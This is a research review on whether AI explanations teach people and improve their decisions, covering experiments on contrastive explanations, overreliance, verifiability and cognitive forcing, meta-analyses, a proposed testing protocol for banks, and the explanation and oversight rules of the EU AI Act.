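Buçinca and colleagues looked for a way to teach people while still showing them the AI's answer. They argue that ordinary explanations, which they call unilateral, list every reason for a recommendation, including those the person already knows.

They built a system that recommends one of seven exercises for a fictional person and contrasts its choice with the one a layperson would probably make. It works in four steps:

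1. One model scores each exercise by how well it fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences. A kinesiology expert's choices determine how much each of these counts. The exercise with the highest score is normally the AI's recommendation.
2. A second model scores the same features with weights learned from 100 choices by 20 laypeople. Its favourite, leaving out the recommended exercise, is the predicted human answer.
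3. The program compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights, and keeps only the features on which they differ.
4. GPT-4 turns the differences into sentences and adds facts that a reader may need, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles.

One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and flexibility, and she likes exercising indoors and in groups. The system predicts that many people would choose resistance training for her, but it recommends pilates. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

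| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her fitness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In a group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The contrastive explanation gives a possible advantage of resistance training, building muscle, and then explains why pilates is better for flexibility. It leaves out the features on which the two exercises are equal. The unilateral explanation describes pilates as gentle enough for Natalie, suited to both of her goals, and usually done indoors and in groups. Someone who had picked resistance training would have to work out which of these reasons counted against their choice.

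In the experiment, 628 people made five choices alone, then fourteen with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. One group had no AI, and the others saw the AI's recommendation with one of four explanations. Two of these explanations served as checks on the predicted human answer. One compared the recommendation with a random exercise, and the other compared it with the choice the participant had just made.

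| | Right answers alone afterwards, adjusted for first-test scores | Effect size compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 0.30 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 0.65 |

The most important comparison is between the predicted contrast and the unilateral explanation. On their own, people who had seen the predicted contrast scored eight percentage points higher, or 0.4 more right answers out of five. This is an effect of 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.60, corrected p = 0.02). Their accuracy when deciding with the AI was not clearly lower, at 56%, compared with 57% when the contrast was the person's own answer and 58% with unilateral explanations. People without the AI got about 31% right.

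It is less certain that predicting the human answer helped. The predicted contrast beat the random one by six points, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A random exercise was often a sensible choice too, so the two explanations may not have differed much. The predictions were also rough. The second model correctly predicted which of two exercises a new person would prefer 69% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues expect models of individual users to teach better.

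Explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with the person's actual answer taught people no more than those that contrasted it with a predicted answer, though the actual answer should have been the ideal contrast. They also made people feel less competent and less free to choose. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so user satisfaction would be a poor guide to which design teaches best.

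Comparisons with the group without AI probably overstate how much all four explanations helped. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the AI groups who got fewer than 20% of answers right, but they describe no such rule for the group without AI. Adjusting for first-test scores only partly corrects this. The study also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so some of the learning may have come from seeing the AI's choices. Comparisons among the four explanations avoid both problems.

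Learning more did not help people resist bad advice. The AI was wrong in four of the fourteen cases, and people followed it in 58% of these, whether they saw unilateral explanations or predicted contrasts. In these cases, the system contrasted its mistake with an even less suitable exercise, which made the wrong recommendation look good.

### Tutorials and training

Explanations can also be used to train people before they make decisions. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) taught people to spot fake hotel reviews, written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple model could classify 86% of the reviews correctly from their words. Some participants read guidelines based on patterns found using such models, for example that genuine reviews give more detail about the room and location. Others judged ten reviews, and after each one they learned whether they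 were right and saw which words had pushed the model's prediction towards genuine or fake. One group did both, and a control group had no training.

Everyone then judged 20 new reviews alone. Trained participants got about 60% right. All five types of tutorial did better than no training, but the difference was significant for only two, the guidelines and the ten randomly chosen reviews. Reviews selected by an algorithm to cover the model's most important words did no better than random ones.

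The guidelines contained no examples, so explanations in words can teach people something by themselves. The improvement from the random reviews, however, may be due entirely to practice, because participants practised and learned the right answers, and no group did this without the highlighted words.

Interviews with 16 students suggest that the highlights were hard to learn from. All 12 who had seen example reviews were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake, and several just memorised words such as "Chicago". People who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, plausibly because they can't describe specific places, but highlighting the word doesn't explain this.

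In a second experiment by Lai and colleagues, people who had done a tutorial and also saw highlights while judging the new reviews got about 70% right. Most of the accuracy gap between people and the model therefore remained, and much of people's improvement depended on seeing the highlights.

The cancer-diagnosis study *Tool and Trainer?* gives a clearer idea of how much people can learn without a detailed explanation. Its 576 participants were medical trainees in China with no experience of reading scans. In the first of two experiments, some trainees attended a workshop on ten scans in which an AI outlined each nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as size and density. They later diagnosed 71.0% of new scans correctly on their own, compared with 67.8% for trainees whose workshop had no AI.

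In the second experiment, where the workshop AI showed only the outline and the probability, accuracy was 82.4% and 77.8%. The paper describes this benefit as smaller than the one with the feature list, but the gain in accuracy was slightly larger (4.7 points compared with 3.2). The two experiments had different participants and measured accuracy on different sets of scans, so comparing them can't establish whether the list helped.

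Trainees who had the AI's full help with the first 15 scans they diagnosed and then lost it gained the most. They got 87.7% of the next 15 right, compared with 77.8% for those who had never had it. Unlike participants in the nutrition experiment, they learned even though the AI gave them its answer. The researchers point out that trainees could compare the scan with the AI's assessment because the two stayed side by side, and had a reason to because the best performers could win money.

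### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

In these studies, the AI taught things that some human expert already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four of the world's best chess players something that perhaps no human knew. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

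The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each chess position. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered. A concept is a vector v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the list of numbers at that step of the preferred line and z⁻ is the list at the same step of the worse line. Of these vectors, the method picks one with few large entries. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero play new positions and the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

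Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop there too, but first used it to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage.

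| | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a verbal explanation or even a name for any concept, although a long sequence of moves explains a good deal to a player who can see why each one works. The study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because the second set of puzzles was easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would help distinguish this from learning the concepts. The researchers made that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned faster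 from examples of the concept than from random positions.

### AI assistance as a whole

Many experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested the effect of an AI assistant as a whole, not of its explanations alone. Their results vary with what the assistant does. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, participants who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes a study in which high-school students who practised mathematics with a general-purpose AI did better during practice but worse in a later exam than students who practised without it. In another study, physics students with an AI tutor designed for their lessons learned more than students in an active-learning class.

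The losses seem to be greatest when the AI does the whole task. *Tool and Trainer?* reviews earlier experiments in which people who got complete solutions lost the most, while those who got hints lost less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was removed. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. But participants chose when to ask, so those who relied on the AI most may have been worse at the puzzles from the start.

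An assistant can also improve decisions without changing people's skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Karny and colleagues found immediate benefits but detected neither learning nor a loss of skill afterwards.

### When people learn something useful

Feedback on people's own answers helps them learn but isn't essential. In the nutrition experiments, people who were told whether their answer was right learned about twice as much if they also saw an explanation. People learned just as much from an explanation shown without the AI's answer, even though they got no feedback on those questions.

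Effort seems to help most when people spend it on the explanation. Answering before seeing the AI's advice takes effort, but it did not produce extra learning in the nutrition experiment or a clear advantage in the exercise experiment. Explanations without an answer made people apply the new fact themselves. Contrastive explanations may also have made people engage with the explanation, by giving them two options to compare, but the experiment did not measure effort directly.

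Such designs may widen differences between people. People who said they enjoy demanding thinking learned more from explanations without answers than others did (0.39 vs. 0.26). With predicted contrasts, enjoyment of thinking made no clear difference, but people who said they were open to opposing evidence got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for less open people.

People's prior knowledge determines which explanations they can use. The grandmasters could learn from the moves alone because they understood the positions, while the students looking at fake reviews needed someone to tell them why "Chicago" mattered. People also learn little from an explanation that covers only what they already know. Predicting what a human would answer is meant to solve this problem. Existing beliefs can interfere with learning too, as when the confident estate agents discounted explanations that contradicted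 what they believed.

Finally, the explanation has to be right. The Meal Assistant never made a mistake, and the exercise AI supported even its wrong recommendations with true facts about exercise, so neither experiment shows what happens when the facts are false. The architecture experiment suggests that false reasons can at least make people worse at explaining what they know. A pattern can also hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. The tutorial used only reviews of Chicago hotels. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may be part of a specific comparison with another city. Someone who had memorised the word as a sign of a fake review could then be misled.

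## When do explanations improve decisions, and how should they be designed and tested?

Organisations usually show explanations to help people with the current decision, not to train them for later ones. On average, adding explanations to AI advice improves the current decision very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which every decision was either right or wrong. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) than people who had AI advice without explanations.

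Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or excluding participants afterwards, and the weaker studies reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Benefit of adding explanations to advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactual ones.

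*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical experiment. In it, 300 people judged 50 cases each, either whether someone had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. The explanations were short rules listing a few features that were enough to determine the AI's prediction. In the income task, the AI's advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations had no significant further effect (p = 0.28). In the reoffending task, neither advice nor explanations clearly helped. Participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so Haag's average benefit would be about one point here.

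Newer experiments have had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although they became more confident. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

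Reviews of medical studies can make explanations look more helpful, depending on what they count. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But most of these studies compared clinicians before and after they got help, so the improvement includes the benefit of the AI's advice as well as any benefit of the explanations. For example, nearly all of the improvement among the neurosurgeons who read brain scans came from the predictions alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of explanations and performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two.

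### Two experiments that differ from the average

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found much larger benefits among people doing their normal work. Workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products, and 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and half also saw a heatmap of the image areas that contributed to it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed.

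| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory: followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Factory: overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: followed right predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Radiology: overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

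With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more of the right predictions and rejected more of the wrong ones, without taking longer. The radiologists accepted more of both the right and the wrong predictions. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so their whole improvement came from healthy X-rays, where the published averages imply that accuracy rose from about 68% to 77%. The factory workers also had a picture of a faultless product beside each item, so they could check whether a component was missing from the spot the heatmap highlighted. The radiologists had nothing similar to compare with.

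In a pilot study by Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 121 people decided on 12 loan applications with AI advice that was wrong on four. One group also saw how much money the AI expected them to make or lose with each choice. They followed wrong advice 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for people who saw only the advice, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 65.5% and 65.9%, because people who saw the expected gains or losses also followed right advice more often. Most of the extra agreement came from cases with an expected loss, which suggests that the prospect of losing money made people less willing to question the AI.

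### Better than a person, worse than the AI

An explanation can improve people's decisions but still leave those decisions worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

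AI explanations made no significant difference in that analysis. But the analysis compared experiments with explanations to other experiments without them, so Haag's comparison of groups within the same study is better evidence.

In *AutoAnalysis*, an October update covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and included 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks.

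### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that verifying must take less effort than solving the task from scratch. They propose this as a reason why explanations so often fail to help.

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can check that the path never crosses a wall, and if it doesn't, the answer is right, however the AI found it. Now suppose an AI predicts that a loan applicant will default and gives "income: −12%, phone-charging habits: −9%" as its explanation. A loan officer may find these numbers sensible or strange, but she can't use them to check whether the applicant will repay.

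The same explanation format can make an answer easy to check in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some enthusiastic phrases, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may criticize the film elsewhere.

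Some explanations can confirm an answer but not refute it. If an AI says a maze has a way out, a path that avoids the walls and reaches an exit proves the answer right. A path that crosses a wall shows only that the AI's reasoning is wrong, because the maze may still have another way out. Other answers can't be checked when people need them. Whether a defendant reoffends depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, so no explanation could let a judge verify the prediction.

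Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, advice with just a confidence score also worked, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. In a think-aloud experiment by Chen and colleagues, similar past cases also helped people beat the AI, although a similar case can't prove that an answer is right. Explanations may therefore help most reliably when they allow verification, but they may also help in other ways.

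### The cost of checking

People also have to find checking worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with 731 participants across five maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A simulated AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

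In the first experiment, with 340 people, explanations made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, so the result only partly supports their theory. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. For example, a highlighted path is easier to check than a written list of turns. People also overrelied less when a right answer earned them more money.

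In an invented example, a person earns 100 cents for a right answer. Solving a large maze takes effort worth 30 cents, and following the highlighted path takes effort worth 10. If the path is blocked, she has to solve the maze after all. The table shows her expected earnings minus the value of her effort.

| | Accept the answer | Solve the maze | Check the path first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, AI wrong 20% of the time | 80 | 70 | 84 |
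| Small maze (solving or checking costs 5), AI wrong 20% of the time | 80 | 95 | 94 |
| Large maze, AI wrong 2% of the time | 98 | 70 | 89.4 |

In the first row, the explanation changes her best choice from accepting the answer to checking it (100 − 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 84). She can solve a small maze herself, so the explanation adds nothing there. In the last row, the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile, however clear the path is.

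The last row matters more as AI systems improve. Accepting the AI's answer without checking it is reasonable for someone who loses only a small bonus when the AI is wrong. But when a doctor or loan officer skips the check, much of the harm from a mistake falls on the patient or applicant. Making explanations easier to check helps, but an organisation may also have to give its staff time to check them and a reason to do so.

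### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Buçinca and colleagues report that asking people for a first judgement before showing them the advice reduces overreliance. However, people dislike this, and it adds a step to every case.

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such designs made people follow wrong advice less often, but also right advice less often. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

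Whether forcing helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that, in a task with two possible answers, forcing makes people reject wrong advice 10 percentage points more often and right advice 3 points more often. It then improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than 3/13, or about 23%, of cases. With a more accurate AI, it would make sense to use forcing only where a mistake is especially likely or would be especially serious.

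Feedback on the outcome could teach people when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given any participants feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval for this estimate includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

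None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between them could explain the result. There is also evidence against feedback as the cause. Alufaisan and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both told people the right answer after every decision, and explanations did not clearly improve accuracy in either experiment. Feedback may help only when the explanation contains a usable sign that the AI is wrong. In practice, feedback is also often slow or incomplete. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

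Showing evidence for and against each option is mostly a proposal. Fok and Weld discuss systems that present such evidence without a recommendation, so that people have to decide for themselves. Palod and colleagues tested something similar in their exam-problem experiment, but participants still saw the AI's answer. Those who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This approach also gives people more to read, and a language model can make the weaker side sound as convincing as the stronger one.

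Contrastive explanations, which helped people learn, did not make them any better at resisting the AI's mistakes.

### Suggestions for handling bad explanations

A system could show how uncertain its explanation is. For example, it could run LIME many times and show a range such as "income: −4% to −20%". This would be less misleading than a single bar, but there is little evidence on whether people would use the range well. The range also covers only one source of error, the variation between runs. If the model relies on an irrelevant feature every time, the range will be narrow and the explanation will look trustworthy.

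Developers could also check explanations automatically before anyone sees them. For highlighted text, they could use the test by Papenmeier and colleagues, which checks whether the system gives the same answer from the highlighted words alone. A bird-identification system could check whether its example photographs show the species it named. A second language model could look for contradictions in generated text.

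Removing every explanation that fails such a check could backfire, because experts in the bird experiment seem to have treated a mismatched explanation as a warning. If the system replaced the mismatched photographs with matching ones without notice, it would make its mistakes more persuasive. A safer design would tell the person that the explanation failed a check and ask her to judge the case without it.

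The most radical option is to withhold explanations from the people who make the decisions. Some evidence supports this. The investors made better decisions with predictions alone than with predictions and bars, and written rationales have persuaded people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Developers and auditors could still see the explanations. Fok and Weld think explanations may be better suited to debugging and auditing than to individual decisions. But without explanations, staff lose a chance to learn from the system or to notice that it relies on something absurd. A compromise is to let people open an explanation when they want one, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues.

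### A protocol for testing explanations

Suppose a bank wants to know whether it should show SHAP values to its loan officers. It could use old applications with known outcomes, so that the experiment affects no real applicants, and proceed as follows:

1. Randomly assign officers to work without AI, with opaque predictions, or with predictions and explanations.
2. Before anyone sees the AI, have all officers decide a set of applications alone. Also ask them how much each feature changes the chance of repayment, and how sure they are.
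3. Let the groups work with their assigned help. Include right and wrong advice, each with both right and wrong explanations. Every application should appear with a right explanation for some officers and a wrong one for others, so that differences between applications can't distort the result.
4. Take the AI away and test everyone on new applications, then ask about their beliefs again. Some of these applications should be ones that an officer would misjudge if she had learned a false rule from a wrong explanation.
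5. Test a different domain, such as choosing tenants, where at least one of the AI's patterns doesn't hold.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several weeks later, with no use of the AI in between. Afterwards, tell the officers which explanations were wrong.

The third step involves a compromise between realism and the number of mistakes officers see. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, as it might be in practice, an officer who judges 40 applications will see only two mistakes. The bank could include more, but officers may then become more suspicious than they would be at work. One solution is to show some officers mistakes at the realistic rate and others at a higher rate, and see whether their behaviour differs.

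The experiment also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 2 × (2.8/d)² people. That is more than 1,900 people per group for Haag's average effect of 0.09, and about 175 for an effect of 0.3. Adjusting for scores in the first test reduces these numbers, but a finding of "no significant harm" in a small trial is still very weak evidence that explanations are safe.

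### What would a rational person do?

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of how well people decide. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same AI advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If researchers define "overreliance" as following advice that turns out to be wrong, the same decision counts as good in one case and as overreliance in the other.

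Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend comparing people with a rational agent who has the same information. Let θ be the unknown outcome and v everything the person sees, including the advice and any explanation. If π(v, θ) is the probability that the two occur together, the agent's belief after seeing v is

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′),

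where the sum runs over all possible outcomes θ′. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected score under this belief.

For example, suppose the bank earns €200 on a loan that is repaid and loses €600 on a default, so lending pays only if the chance of repayment is above 75%. Overall, 70% of applicants would repay. The AI predicts repayment for 60% of applicants, and 85% of these repay. For a third of these favourable predictions, the explanation shows that the AI used an unreliable input, and only 65% of these applicants repay. Of the other two-thirds, 95% repay.

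| Information | Best policy | Expected profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Refuse everyone | €0 |
| AI advice | Lend if the AI predicts repayment | 0.6 × €80 = €48 |
| Advice and explanation | Lend if the AI predicts repayment and used reliable inputs | 0.4 × €160 = €64 |

The explanation is worth at most €16 per applicant here. If officers earn €40 with advice alone and €44 with explanations, they have gained a quarter of that, and better training or a clearer display might get them the rest. But if the best possible profit were €48 with or without explanations, the explanations would add no information about repayment. They could then help only by making the existing information easier to use, and redesigning the bars would probably achieve little.

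The comparison is fair only if participants know how the researchers will score them and can learn how the advice relates to outcomes, for example from practice cases with answers. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions and found that only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

### What EU law requires

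Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act also deals with oversight by the people who use the system.

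Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. A feature-based explanation may help them interpret the output, but the article doesn't prescribe any particular kind of explanation.

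Most of these rules did not yet apply in late 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an EU regulation amending the act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The oversight requirements in Article 14 are among these rules.

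Whether the amendment also postponed Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk requirements, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, and AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, says the amendment postpones the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. If an applicant had asked a bank for an explanation in December 2026, the bank might have objected that the right could not yet be used.

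Neither article requires evidence that explanations improve the decisions of the people who see them. A bank could send every refused applicant an accurate explanation and never find out how months of seeing SHAP values had affected its loan officers' beliefs. Article 14 comes closer, because it is hard to show that oversight is effective without testing whether people catch the system's mistakes. The act's general duties on risk management and testing might lead a provider to run such a test, but they don't require an unaided test, a control group shown opaque predictions or a follow-up weeks later.
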